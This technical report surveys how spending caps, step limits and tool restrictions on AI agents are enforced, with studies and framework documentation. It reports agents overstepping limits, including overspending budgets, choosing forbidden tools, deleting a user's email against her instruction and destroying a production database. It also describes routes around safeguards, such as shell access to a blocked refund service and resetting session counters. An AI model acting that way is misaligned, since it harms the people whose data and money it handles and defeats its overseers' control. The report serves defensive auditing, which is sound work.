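*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stay within a spending budget. Each of 765 tasks came with 50 units to spend and about 20 tools that cost between 5 and 50 units per call. GPT-4.1 mini overspent in 65.5% of tasks when it had no information about costs, and in 32.8% when the prompt gave the prices and a running total. For GPT-5 nano, the rate fell from 75.3% to 12.4%. Much of the overspending came from repeated retries. When software enforced the budget, neither model exceeded it.

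In both experiments, the harness kept count for the model. The shop's policy has no counter, so its agent would have to count its own turns from the conversation. A current frontier model might do much better than these small ones, but the shop would have to measure that.

### How a long run can lose the instruction

An instruction can influence the model only while it is in the model's input. Compaction, which summarises older messages in a long conversation, can remove it. For example, the summary of a long ticket might record that the mug was broken and that the agent checked the order, but leave out "do not issue refunds". From the next turn on, the model works without that rule. It may also lose count of its steps, because the turns it would count are gone. The harness reports no error, because the summarising worked as intended.

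When Anthropic's Agent SDK compacts a conversation, instructions from the first message may disappear. Anthropic therefore advises developers to put lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the SDK adds to every request. The model can still disregard them. The SDK also records a marker each time it compacts a conversation, so an auditor can find the runs in which an early instruction may have been lost and read what the agent did next.

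This seems to be what happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a secondary account that quotes her posts, describes how she connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction apparently dropped out when the agent compressed the conversation. The agent then began deleting messages. She tried to stop it from her phone but couldn't, and had to run to the computer it was on.

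When Yue later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied that it did and had violated it. This is weak evidence against the explanation that summarising removed the instruction, because her question mentioned the instruction and the model could have agreed that it remembered even if the original was gone. The weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox were also poor evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one, because the small inbox may never have filled the model's context.

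In another well-known failure, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in a production database, as Qu and colleagues note. Baracaldo appears to use the same incident as an example. A model that loses an instruction can do the data's owner about as much harm as one that disregards it, and the access control Baracaldo recommends guards against both.

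### Why the rates differ so much

These experiments all concern limits that rest on text, but they count different things.

| Study | How the agent learned the limit | What counted as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppala | List of permitted tools in the system prompt | Picking a forbidden tool when it had to pick one | 4.0–37.0% of tasks |
| Dhuri | Rule in a project file | Attempting a forbidden request | 2 of 45 runs |
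| Zhang and colleagues | The user's request, often by inference | Any unauthorised action on a prepared list | 19.2% of runs |
| Qu and colleagues | Paragraph on the scope of consent | Changing things or reading sensitive files out of scope | 0.0–3.9% of scenarios |
| Liu and colleagues | Prices and running total in the prompt | Spending more than the budget | 12.4–32.8% of tasks |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Uppala wrote requests for which a forbidden tool was the best fit, whereas Dhuri's agents could stop and report a problem, and usually did. *SNARE* (2026) describes a method that adapts its scenarios to bring out overeager behaviour in coding agents, and reports such behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks over 10,000 runs. That figure is close to Zhang and colleagues' 19.2%, most likely by coincidence, since the tasks, agents and definitions all differ.

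The harness can matter as much as the model. On Qu and colleagues' larger set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. Zhang and colleagues also used OpenHands, but the averages for their three harnesses were all between 18.1% and 19.7%. They gave every agent a way to consult the user, which may explain why the harnesses differed so little.

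None of these rates applies directly to the shop, because most of its tickets won't give the agent a reason to issue a refund. Suppose one ticket in 50 does, and the model breaks the limit in 4% of those cases, which was Llama's rate with the allowlist. The shop would then see one improper refund per 1,250 tickets, or about 40 over 50,000. A few hundred ordinary tickets might well include none.

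## Iteration limits: what is counted and which loop is covered

Software counts far more reliably than the small models in the budget tests did, but someone has to specify what it counts. "At most 20 steps per ticket" doesn't specify the unit (what adds one to the count), the scope (whose actions add to it) or the reset rule (when the count goes back to zero). Until the shop defines these, a developer can enforce the policy as written and still let the agent do far more than the policy's author intended.

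### What counts as a step

The broken-mug ticket took four turns and four model calls but only three tool calls, because Anthropic counts the final text reply as a turn. With a cap of three turns, the shop's agent would have looked up the order, searched the help pages and drafted the reply, but the run would have ended before the closing message.

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, has a "recursion limit" that caps a different unit, the super-step. LangGraph treats an agent as a graph in which each node is a function, such as one that calls the model or one that runs tools. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, nodes that run one after another take a super-step each, while nodes that run in parallel share one.

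Counting super-steps can give a very different total from counting actions. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50 and never hit the limit. Another user, pawel-twardziak, had read the source code and replied that a round of tool calls takes one super-step, however many tools run in it. An agent that calls the model N times therefore uses one super-step to start, N for the model calls and N − 1 for the rounds of tools between them, or 2N in total, so 17 model calls use 34 super-steps.

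Some hooks add to the count because LangChain turns each of them into a node. With one hook before the run and one before each model call, N model calls take 3N + 1 super-steps, so a limit of 50 allows 16 model calls instead of 25. A developer who adds a hook for logging could shorten the agent's runs by a third without changing the limit. The formula needs testing before anyone relies on it. The reply assumed that nirgi's agent had these two hooks, but then its 17 model calls would have needed 52 super-steps and the run should have failed.

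A cap on turns doesn't limit tool calls either. TanStack's *maxIterations*, a setting in a toolkit for web developers, counts model turns, and one turn can produce many parallel tool calls, according to its documentation. To limit how many emails an agent sends or records it changes, the shop should count tool calls.

The harness resends the conversation with every model call, so a running total of tokens grows faster with each turn, according to the documentation of Strands Agents, another framework. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the model will have processed 210,000 tokens after 20 turns and 820,000 after 40, ignoring output. Doubling the token budget from 210,000 to 420,000 allows only eight more turns.

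A spending cap protects the shop's budget directly, but it is a poor measure of behaviour. If the shop moves to a model that costs a tenth as much, the same cap allows about ten times as much activity. The effect of a time limit depends on how busy the model provider is, so the same ticket might finish on one day and time out on another.

### Whose steps count, and when the count restarts

The OpenAI Agents SDK caps the number of turns in each run. As OpenAI's *Running agents* explains, if one agent hands the conversation to another, the second continues in the same loop, so its turns count towards the same cap. When one agent calls another as a tool, however, OpenAI treats the second agent's work as a nested run. The call presumably counts as part of one turn towards the outer cap, however many turns the nested agent takes. OpenAI also calls a whole run "a single logical turn", which is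 the wider sense of "turn" that Bolin uses for Codex.

The cap in CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, is narrower. It applies to one agent working on a single task, according to CrewAI's *What advanced customization options are available for tailoring and enhancing agent behavior*. A team with five tasks and a cap of 20 can therefore take 100 iterations in one job.

Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit (ADK) is inconsistent about whether the cap on model calls applies to each run or each session. *Runtime Configuration* describes it as a cap per run, while *Part 4* of a guide to live streaming describes the same setting as a cap per session. The difference matters because an ADK session can continue across many runs and even a restart of the application. The Java reference supports the per-run reading, since it describes the counter as covering calls made during one invocation.

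Reset rules are easier to miss. If a customer's message is still waiting when an agent in the Claude Agent SDK reaches its turn cap, the SDK starts on that message with a fresh count. Suppose three more messages are waiting when the shop's agent reaches its cap of 20, and the harness handles them one after another. The agent could take 80 turns on one ticket without exceeding its cap. The SDK's spending cap is a better backstop because it counts spending across messages, including by subagents, until someone clears the conversation.

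LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* is an add-on that can cap model calls per run or per thread (a stored conversation that may include many runs), but neither cap applies unless the developer sets it. The equivalent for tool calls, *toolCallLimitMiddleware*, counts a run's calls from the last human message onwards and a thread's calls across the entire message history. An auditor should test whether the thread count falls when compaction shortens that history, as it might.

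### When the cap depends on an identifier

Some companies count model calls outside the agent, in a gateway that passes requests to model providers. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a cap based on this count. Each request includes a session identifier. The gateway adds one to that session's count and rejects requests above the maximum. The cap can cover a whole tree of agents if every subagent sends the same identifier.

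This limit is weak because the caller supplies the session identifier. LiteLLM can't count a request that has no identifier towards a session, and according to the documentation, it rejects such requests only if the developer turns that option on. Even then, the gateway checks only that an identifier is present. A harness that generates a new identifier after each error, or for each subagent, starts a new count each time. An agent with a shell and access to the key could do the same by writing its own requests.

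The counters also expire after an hour by default. If a customer replies the next morning, the agent's count restarts from zero on the same ticket. To enforce a limit per ticket, the shop would need its harness to send the ticket number as the identifier, the gateway to refuse requests without an identifier, and the counter to last as long as a ticket can stay open.

### The defaults

A developer who sets nothing gets whatever the framework provides.

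| Framework and setting | What it counts | Default | When the count restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK, `max_turns` | Turns, including the final text reply | No cap | For a message left waiting at the cap |
| Claude Agent SDK, `max_budget_usd` | Money, including subagents' spending | No cap | When someone clears the conversation |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_turns` | Passes through the loop, including those after a handoff | 10 | Each run |
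| LangGraph for JavaScript, `recursionLimit` | Super-steps | 25 | Each run |
| CrewAI, `max_iter` | One agent's iterations on one task | 20 | Each task |
| Google ADK, `max_llm_calls` | Model calls | 500 | Each run |

Two of these defaults come from weaker sources. The OpenAI figure is from a copy of the SDK's interface description for version 0.6.0, hosted by Tessl. The CrewAI figure is from a reply in a forum thread, *Agent stops in the middle and never goes to the end*. Defaults can change between versions, so an auditor should read them from the installed software, and a company that relies on a cap should set it explicitly.

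An agent that never stopped by itself could make 10 model calls under OpenAI's default, 12 in LangGraph without hooks, 500 in ADK and an unlimited number in the Claude SDK. If the shop moved its agent from OpenAI's framework to the Claude SDK and left the cap unset, the agent would lose its 10-call limit without anyone having decided to remove it.

A default also applies only if nobody overrides it. Setting the cap to zero or a negative number in ADK makes it unlimited, as does setting it to `None` in recent versions of OpenAI's SDK. In LangGraph, the limit is passed in the call that starts a run, and LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* shows how a caller can raise it to 1,000. If the shop's code starts the agent in four places, an auditor has to check all four. LangChain also warns that in JavaScript the limit must be at the top level of the configuration, not under the `configurable` key.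 A developer who misplaces it presumably gets the default of 25 and may never notice, because the agent still stops eventually.

### Caps that multiply

Suppose the shop caps its agent at 10 turns and lets it start subagents, each with a cap of 20. If the agent starts four subagents in every turn, the run can reach

10 + 10 × 4 × 20 = 810 turns.

If the main agent is capped at 10 turns and can start four subagents per turn, each capped at 20 turns, a run can reach 10 + 10 × 4 × 20 = 810 turns without any agent exceeding its cap. The total is 730 if the main agent keeps its last turn for a text reply, because it then has only nine turns in which to start subagents. If each subagent can also start four subagents of its own per turn, again capped at 20 turns each, one subagent and those it starts can take 20 + 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,620 turns, and the whole run can reach 10 + 10 × 4 × 1,620 = 64,810.

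Few real runs would come near these numbers, but a limit is supposed to hold in the worst case. Someone who reads "maximum 10 turns" in the settings would underestimate the worst case by a factor of 81 or more. Lowering the individual caps helps, but their product still grows with every level of subagents. A single counter for the whole tree avoids this problem.

The shop's policy could then read "at most 20 model calls per ticket, counting those of all subagents, with no restart until the ticket closes". This is longer than the original, but a developer can implement it and an auditor can check it.

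### Whether the cap is on the loop that repeats

A cap can also be on the wrong loop. Suppose the shop adds a second model that reviews each draft reply and sends the agent back to work if the draft isn't good enough. The code starts a new run for every attempt and caps each run at 20 turns, but nothing limits the number of attempts. If the reviewer rejected every draft, the agent would keep running indefinitely. The limit lacks bound coverage, which means it applies to part of the process but not to the loop that repeats the attempts.

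*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure an infinite agentic loop. Their program IAL-SCAN, published in July 2026, checks source code for such loops without running it.

Many agent loops contain no visible loop in the code, so searching for the word `while` would miss them. A developer may register a tool in one file and define a transition in another, and the framework connects them at run time. IAL-SCAN therefore first translates the code of eight frameworks into a common description of what decides whether to continue, what calls a model or a tool, what adds to stored data such as the conversation, and what might end the run.

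IAL-SCAN builds a graph from this description. The nodes are the controlling decisions, the costly calls, the growing data and the parts of the program that contain them. An edge connects two nodes if execution can pass from one to the other, including through the framework. IAL-SCAN then leaves out the exits and looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in which a path leads from every node to every other. Any such group can repeat. IAL-SCAN keeps a group as a candidate if the agent can reach it and repeating it makes costly calls or adds to stored data. Finally, it checks what decides whether the loop repeats, and whether a limit covers that loop.

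An exit that the model chooses doesn't count as a limit. In the open-source project bisheng, for example, a function calls the model in a loop. If the model requests a web search, the function adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting searches. It will probably do so, and usually soon, but nothing in the code guarantees it. The code contains a `break`, a command that exits a loop, but it exits only a smaller loop inside the one that calls the model.

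An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar problem. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message asking for a real output and tries again, with no limit on attempts. LangGraph's recursion limit would not stop this kind of loop if it ran inside a single node, because LangGraph would count the node as one super-step however many times its code called the model.

The shop's review loop has the reverse mistake. Hou and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which a turn cap on a nested agent doesn't cover an outer loop where an evaluator keeps sending work back. A limit on the outer loop has to count passes through that loop, and its counter must not restart on each pass. Either each loop needs its own limit, or one budget has to cover everything.

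### What IAL-SCAN found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, all applications rather than tutorials or frameworks. It found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then discarded the candidates that looked harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each one and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

Unlimited retries after a failure were the most common kind, with 17 cases. Another 16 involved repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. Auditors can easily overlook the retries, because people who ask about a step limit are usually thinking of the main loop, not the error-handling code.

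The researchers confirmed these by reading the code and finding no effective limit. They don't report making the loops run forever, and most of the loops may never do so. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of how common the problem is, because nobody read the code of the thousands of projects in which IAL-SCAN found no candidates. IAL-SCAN also counts a framework's default limit as sufficient, so a project that passes may depend on a default that changes in the next version.

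In all six false alarms, the loop did have a limit, but it was hard to find because it was set by something like a counter outside the loop or a framework default. An auditor reading the code by hand could easily make the same mistake.

Hou and colleagues removed parts of IAL-SCAN one at a time to see which ones mattered. They also ran the full version three times on the 264 projects.

| Version | Candidates | Reports | Confirmed failures | False alarms |
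|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, first run | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Full, second run | 340 | 73 | 64 | 9 |
| Full, third run | 340 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without the check for bound coverage | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without knowledge of the frameworks | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the test for agent-related loops | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
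| Without the language model | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The figures from Hou and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the check for bound coverage improves the results. Without the check, IAL-SCAN produced the same numbers of reports, confirmed failures and false alarms as the full version on its third run. Run-to-run variation in the language model's decisions could alone explain the eight lost failures. The model may also duplicate the check, since it can discard a candidate because the loop has a firm limit. The evidence that knowledge of the frameworks helps is much stronger, because removing it increased false alarms from 6 to 215.

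The choice of language model also matters. Given the same 340 candidates, three other models kept only 41, 47 and 54 of the 68 confirmed failures. Someone auditing a single company would do better to skip this step, because the 264 projects averaged 1.3 candidates each and a person can read that many loops in an afternoon.

### Whether a general coding agent would do as well

A company probably already has a coding agent and might prefer to use it to look for unbounded loops. Hou and colleagues tried this on the 264 projects with Codex, also using GPT-5.5. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures, produced 140 reports, and used 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-SCAN. When they sent files to the model one at a time, it found only 23 of the 68 failures and produced 183 reports.

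The design of the comparison favours IAL-SCAN. IAL-SCAN itself found the 68 failures, so it could not have missed any of them, and the projects are those where it had found candidates. Codex had three minutes per project and hit the time limit or an error in 75 projects. The file-by-file method read only 12,958 of the 34,634 Python files, and many of those only in part.

The researchers found seven more real failures by reviewing what the two other methods had reported and IAL-SCAN had not. IAL-SCAN had therefore found 68 of 75 known failures, or 91%, but its true share is probably lower because all three methods may have missed some. An auditor can reasonably use IAL-SCAN for a cheap, repeatable list of candidates and a coding agent for loops that IAL-SCAN doesn't recognise. IAL-SCAN handles only Python, for instance, and has trouble with custom schedulers.

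### What a cap guarantees about length and cost

If a cap covers a loop, it is possible to prove how long the loop can run. In *λ_A*, published in April 2026, Qin Liu sets out a small formal language for describing agents, based on the lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for functions. Liu writes a loop with a cap of *n* as fix*ₙ*. Each time the loop's body runs, it receives the current state and a copy of the loop with a cap of *n* − 1, which it can call to continue. A loop with a cap of 0 returns its input unchanged.

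The termination theorem is that fix*ₙ* ends after at most *n* passes if every model call and tool call ends. The proof is by induction. A loop with a cap of 0 makes no passes. With a larger cap, the first pass is followed by a loop with a cap of *n* − 1, which makes at most *n* − 1 passes, for a total of at most *n*. The theorem applies whether or not the model decides to stop. But if a tool hangs, the loop hangs too, so each call also needs a time limit.

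The written proof also assumes that each pass continues the loop at most once, which Liu's typing rules don't require. A body that calls the loop twice in each pass still finishes, but with a cap of *n* it can take 2ⁿ − 1 passes, which is three for a cap of 2 and more than a million for a cap of 20. An ordinary agent loop continues only once per turn, so the theorem applies to it. An agent that starts copies of itself as subagents is more like the loop that calls itself twice.

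Liu then gives an upper limit on total cost of *n* times the cost of the most expensive single call, but this limit is too low. The proof counts one outside call per pass, but in Liu's description of a pass, the model chooses an action and a tool then carries it out, which makes two calls. If both cost the same, the total can be twice the stated maximum. Liu verified the termination theorem with Coq, a program that checks proofs, but does not list the cost limit among the verified results.

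Liu's example gives a maximum cost of $0.20 for an agent with a cap of 20 steps and a model that costs $0.01 per call, which is correct if tools are free. Elsewhere, Liu compares predictions with actual runs, allows two calls per step for agents that use tools, and mentions a maximum of $0.40. The runs couldn't have exposed the error, because none of the five test agents made more calls than it had steps, and the one with a cap of 20 made only 15 calls.

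A corrected limit has to treat the two kinds of call separately and allow for tools that run in parallel. Let *m* be the highest cost of a model call, *t* the highest cost of a tool call, and *k* the largest number of tool calls in one turn. One turn costs at most *m* + *kt*, so

total cost ≤ *n* × (*m* + *kt*).

With 20 turns, up to four tool calls per turn and $0.01 for each model or tool call, the maximum cost is 20 × ($0.01 + 4 × $0.01) = $1.00, which is five times Liu's figure. If the harness can retry each failed call twice, the maximum triples to $3.00. The value of *m* should be the cost of a model call late in the run, when the conversation is longest.

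The same formula works for subagents if *t* covers a subagent's entire run. If each turn counts as 1, ten turns that each start four 20-turn subagents come to 10 × (1 + 4 × 20) = 810.

The formula gives a useful limit only if something limits *k*, and none of the turn or model-call caps in the table of defaults does. Nirgi's agent made nearly four tool calls per round on average, and a model could request many more, up to the maximum length of its response. A company that wants to promise a maximum cost therefore needs to cap tool calls as well as turns, or cap spending directly.

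### Checking configuration files

Liu also wrote a program that checks agents' configuration files for mistakes. For example, it reports a cap of zero as an error because such a loop does nothing. In Google's ADK, a cap of zero can be a mistake for the opposite reason, because it means that the loop has no limit. The program also reports group conversations between agents that have neither a maximum number of turns nor a message that ends them.

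The program reported at least one error in 94.1% of 835 configurations from GitHub. The share of agents that were actually broken may be lower, because Liu examined 50 of the errors by hand and found that 23 were false alarms. In those cases, the missing setting was in the Python code or the environment. When the program also read the Python code, only one of those false alarms remained. An auditor who reads only the configuration file may therefore report that a cap is missing when the code sets it. Presumably, the auditor could also report that a cap is in place when the code overrides it.

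The program's stopping check is less useful for an audit. It looks for a `terminate` tool, which the model calls when it has finished. It reports an error if a configuration has neither this tool nor another way to stop, as 88 did. It gave a warning to another 95 that had a cap but no `terminate` tool. A configuration with a `terminate` tool and no stated cap also gets only a warning, although its loop may stop only when the model decides to.

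## Tool restrictions: what the agent sees, calls and can bring about

Enforcing a rule such as "Never issue refunds" doesn't require a counter, as a step limit does, but a developer can still enforce the wrong thing. The rule prohibits an effect, returning money to a customer, while most settings that restrict agents apply to tools. Blocking `issue_refund` prevents one way of returning money, but the agent may still have others, depending on what else it can use.

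### Shown, callable and reachable

An auditor has to distinguish three properties. A tool is shown if its definition is in the model's input. A tool call with particular arguments is callable if the harness would execute it when the model requests it. An effect is reachable if some sequence of such calls would produce it, given the tools' credentials and network connections.

An agent may see a tool that it can't call, for instance because a rule blocks every call to it. If a developer removes a tool's definition from the list the agent sees, the agent can still call the tool if the harness runs calls that use its name.

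Blocking a tool call prevents an effect only if the agent has no other way to produce it. The shop's ban therefore fails if the agent can issue refunds through the shell. That requires a program that can send the request, a network connection to the payment service and a key that allows refunds, so the shop can close this route by removing any one of them. For example, it could run `issue_refund` on a separate server and keep the key only there.

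The shell may not be the only other route to a refund. The order system might have a tool that lowers an order's price and automatically credits the difference. Or the agent might be able to add a line to a file that a nightly job uses to make payments, so the refund would go out hours after the run ended. An auditor who starts from the agent's list of tools can easily miss the nightly job. It is safer to start from the payment service and work backwards through everything that can trigger a payment.

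| What the shop does | Is `issue_refund` shown? | Does the harness run it? | Is a refund reachable through the shell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the ban in the system prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the tool off the list | No | Yes, if nothing checks calls | Yes |
| Blocks the call in the harness | Depends on the rule | No | Yes |
| Blocks the call and keeps the payment key away from the shell | Depends on the rule | No | No |
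| Gives the agent only a key without refund rights | Yes | Yes, but the payment service refuses | No |

In Claude Code, the coding agent on which the Agent SDK is built, a rule against editing a folder covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as writing files. Anthropic points out that the rule doesn't cover a script that the agent runs and that opens files itself. A rule against a shell command is similarly weak because it matches the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that it "isn't a security boundary around the program". For limits that have to hold, Anthropic recommends the sandbox, where the operating system restricts every process that a shell command starts.

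### Settings whose names mislead

The Agent SDK's `allowed_tools` setting approves the listed tools in advance, so the harness runs them without asking anyone. Most people would probably take it for a list of the only tools the agent may use, but all other tools remain available, and other rules determine whether the harness runs them. The setting that blocks tools is `disallowed_tools`.

Whether an agent can call an unlisted tool depends largely on a separate setting, the permission mode. In the default mode, the harness denies a call that needs approval unless something approves it. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it approves nearly every call. In Anthropic's example, an agent in that mode can still run shell commands and write files even though its `allowed_tools` contains only `Read`. If the shop listed only three harmless tools, `read_order`, `search_docs` and `draft_reply`, but chose `bypassPermissions`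 so that the agent could work overnight, the agent could still call all five of the shop's tools.

A developer can get closer to a real allowlist by combining `allowed_tools` with the `dontAsk` mode, which denies any call that would otherwise need someone's approval. Calls that never need approval still run, including read-only shell commands, file reads inside the working folder, and subagent launches.

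A developer can also put a check where the harness never runs it. The SDK accepts a function, `canUseTool`, that decides on calls no earlier rule has settled. Suppose the shop relaxes its ban to allow refunds up to $20 and puts the $20 check in this function. It also adds `issue_refund` to `allowed_tools`, since the agent is now supposed to use it. Because of that entry, the harness approves every refund without calling the function. The TypeScript SDK prints a warning about this mistake but doesn't block anything. The check would work in a hook, because hooks run first.

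More than one company uses these names. In an SDK from Qoder, `tools` determines which tools the model is given, `allowed_tools` authorises some of them in advance, and `disallowed_tools` denies tools. In Anthropic's subagent definitions, `tools` is also a true allowlist. An auditor who knows what `allowed_tools` means in one product should still look it up in the next.

A restriction can also have no effect because it uses the wrong name. The option for the main agent in Python is `disallowed_tools`, but in a file that defines a subagent the field is `disallowedTools`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores a field it doesn't recognise there and reports no error, so a developer who copies the Python spelling into the file restricts nothing. A rule that names `Write` and a folder matches no calls, because rules about writing to particular folders have to use the name `Edit`, even for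 the `Write` tool.

### The order in which the harness applies rules

When the model requests a tool, the SDK's harness goes through six steps, and most calls are settled before the last one:

1. Hooks can deny the call or pass it on.
2. Deny rules block it.
3. Ask rules send it to `canUseTool` for confirmation.
4. The permission mode may approve it.
5. Allow rules approve it.
6. `canUseTool` decides whatever is left.

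Deny rules take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, however specific each rule is. So the shop can't deny `issue_refund` in general and allow one kind of refund, because the deny rule would block that kind too. The same order applies across settings files, so if one file denies a tool, no other file can allow it.

The order varies between products and between versions of the same product. A November 2025 copy of Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* puts allow rules before ask rules, and Docker's *Permissions* describes the order deny, allow, ask for its own agent sessions. Suppose the shop has an allow rule for all the order system's tools and an ask rule for `issue_refund`. Under the SDK's current order, a person has to confirm each refund. Under the older order or Docker's, the allow rule would approve the refund without confirmation. The shop could therefore lose this check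 by moving the same rules to another product.

In Claude Code, add-ons called mods can sometimes override a deny rule. Some mods answer permission checks themselves. According to Anthropic, these can approve a call that a deny rule refuses or a hook has blocked if the organisation has no centrally managed settings on the machine and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. Sessions that run on an API key don't use such a login, and many automated agents presumably run that way. An auditor who relies on a deny rule should therefore find out which mods are installed.

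### What subagents inherit

Suppose the shop's agent starts a subagent to search the help pages, and the developer hasn't written a list of tools for it. The subagent then has the shell and any tools from the order system's MCP server. But according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a new subagent doesn't receive the main agent's system prompt or conversation. It could therefore have `issue_refund` without the instruction "never issue refunds".

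Enforced limits carry over much better.

| Where the limit is | Does it apply to a new subagent? |
|---|---|
| Main agent's system prompt | No |
| CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions | Yes, as text to read, unless the subagent's definition leaves the file out |
| Deny rule in a settings file | Yes |
| Hook in a settings file | Yes |
| Hook in another subagent's definition | No |

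Unlike other subagents, a fork copies the conversation so far and gets exactly the same tools as the agent that started it. From version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, the model can start forks without any configuration, though a deny rule can prevent this.

Subagents also inherit `bypassPermissions` from the main agent, even if their definitions set a stricter mode. In recent versions, a subagent whose definition sets `bypassPermissions` runs in that mode only if the main agent does.

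Hooks in a subagent's own file are less dependable than hooks in the settings. Anthropic gives an example of a subagent that should only read a database. It can use the shell, and a hook in its definition runs a script that blocks commands that would change data. If the definition is in a project's folder, Claude Code skips the hook until someone has marked that folder as trusted, but still runs the subagent. Automated sessions don't count as trusted for this purpose, so the hook might work when a developer tests it interactively but not run in a scheduled job that uses the same file. On macOS and Linux, the hook also blocks nothing if the script isn't executable.

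### When a list of permitted servers is only advice

By default, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect it to any MCP server. An organisation can set a list of permitted servers, `allowedMcpServers`, but Claude Code merges this list with lists from other settings files, including the user's own, so an employee can add servers to it. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* calls this a "soft allowlist". To make the list binding, an administrator must also set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, which makes Claude Code use only the organisation's list. The similarly named `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` locks the permission rules but not the server list.

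Whether a soft allowlist counts as enforcement depends on what the company claims. Software applies the list, and the model's output can't override it, but the person using the agent can change it. If the company claims that the agent can't connect to an unlisted server by itself, the list may be enough, provided that the agent can't edit the settings files. If the company claims that none of its agents ever uses an unlisted server, the list isn't enough, because employees can change it.

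Even a binding list can fail to restrict servers if it identifies them by name, because the name is only a label that the user chose. Entries can instead give a server's address or the command that starts it. Anthropic says that an entry by name is not a security control. Cline, another coding agent, matches local servers by their configured name. It also treats an empty list as no restriction, so an administrator who removes the last entry to forbid all local servers would permit all of them.

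Claude Code doesn't check every server against the list. It exempts servers that run inside the application that started the session, so if the shop built its refund tool into its own application, the list wouldn't affect that tool. The exemptions also change between versions. Before version 2.1.259, the servers that an organisation supplied in its own configuration file had to be on the list if one existed. From that version on, most of them load without being listed. An administrator who had used the list to keep some of them out got no notice that they would start loading.

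### Why a proxy should check twice

Some companies put a proxy between their agents and their tool servers to apply the same rules to every agent. The proxy can remove forbidden tools from the list a server sends, refuse forbidden calls, or both.

If the server only filters the list of tools, the agent can still call the hidden ones. A hidden tool's name may be in the model's context, either from earlier in the conversation, before someone withdrew permission, or from a document. The client may also have kept an old copy of the list. If nothing checks the call, the server will probably run it.

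Checking only the calls enforces the limit, but the model still sees the forbidden tools and picks them often enough to matter (in up to 37% of Uppala's tasks, even when the prompt named the permitted tools). Each blocked attempt uses up a turn, and the forbidden tools' definitions take up room in the model's input. Filtering the list mainly helps the agent work well, so an auditor should insist on the check on calls. Only that check can apply a rule about arguments, such as a maximum refund, because the arguments don't exist until the model makes the request.

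Claude Code's deny rules can hide a tool from the model or block calls to it. A rule that consists only of a tool's name removes the tool from the model's view. If someone adds the rule mid-session, after the model has already seen the tool, it also blocks any later calls. A rule that covers only some uses of a tool leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls.

The proxy has to be the agent's only way to reach the servers. If the agent's shell can connect to the order system directly, the agent can still issue a refund even if both of the proxy's checks work perfectly. The order system should accept requests only from the proxy, or apply the same rules itself.

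### A check that never ran

The developer Markus Eisele describes a small, well-documented failure of this kind in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026). He wanted a coding agent, Bob Shell, to change one feature of a small Java application and leave the application's configuration alone. He wrote this in the prompt, but he also wanted a check that would reject a forbidden edit whatever the model decided, so he added a hook that ran a script before the editing tool. The script allowed edits only in two source folders, and the configuration file was outside both.

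The agent changed the feature and its test as Eisele had asked, and the test passed. When he looked at the tool calls, he found that neither edit had gone through his check. He had attached the hook to the tool `write_file`, but the agent had used `apply_diff`, which changes a file by applying a patch. Both edits were in permitted folders, so they did no harm, but the check would not have run for an edit to the configuration file either.

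Eisele extended the hook to four editing tools, including `apply_diff`. On the next attempt the hook ran, but it blocked a Java file edit that his policy allowed. The script looked for the tool's arguments in a field called `input`, as the documentation described, and rejected the call when it couldn't find that field. The session's output showed the arguments under `parameters`, but Eisele noted that the output and the data sent to the hook are separate interfaces, so this didn't settle what the hook received. He rewrote the script to accept `input`, `tool_input`, `parameters` or a bare file path, and the permitted edits went through.

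He also had the script work out where each path really leads before checking whether it was allowed, since a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. The script didn't cover shell commands, which was reasonable for an experiment, but they could still reach the configuration file.

The missing check produced no symptoms. The code was right, the test passed, and Eisele found the problem only by reading the tool calls. The misread input stopped his work, so he noticed it immediately. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults. If the script had let a call through whenever it found no arguments, the repaired hook would have run every time and blocked nothing, and Eisele might well have thought it worked.

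An example hook in Anthropic's documentation fails in the more dangerous direction, by allowing edits it should block. The hook is meant to protect a file that often holds passwords and keys, but it runs only for the tools `Write` and `Edit`. Anthropic warns that it doesn't run when the model writes the file with a shell command, and that on Windows it doesn't recognise the file's path and lets the edit through. Developers copy examples like this one, and some will presumably miss the warning.

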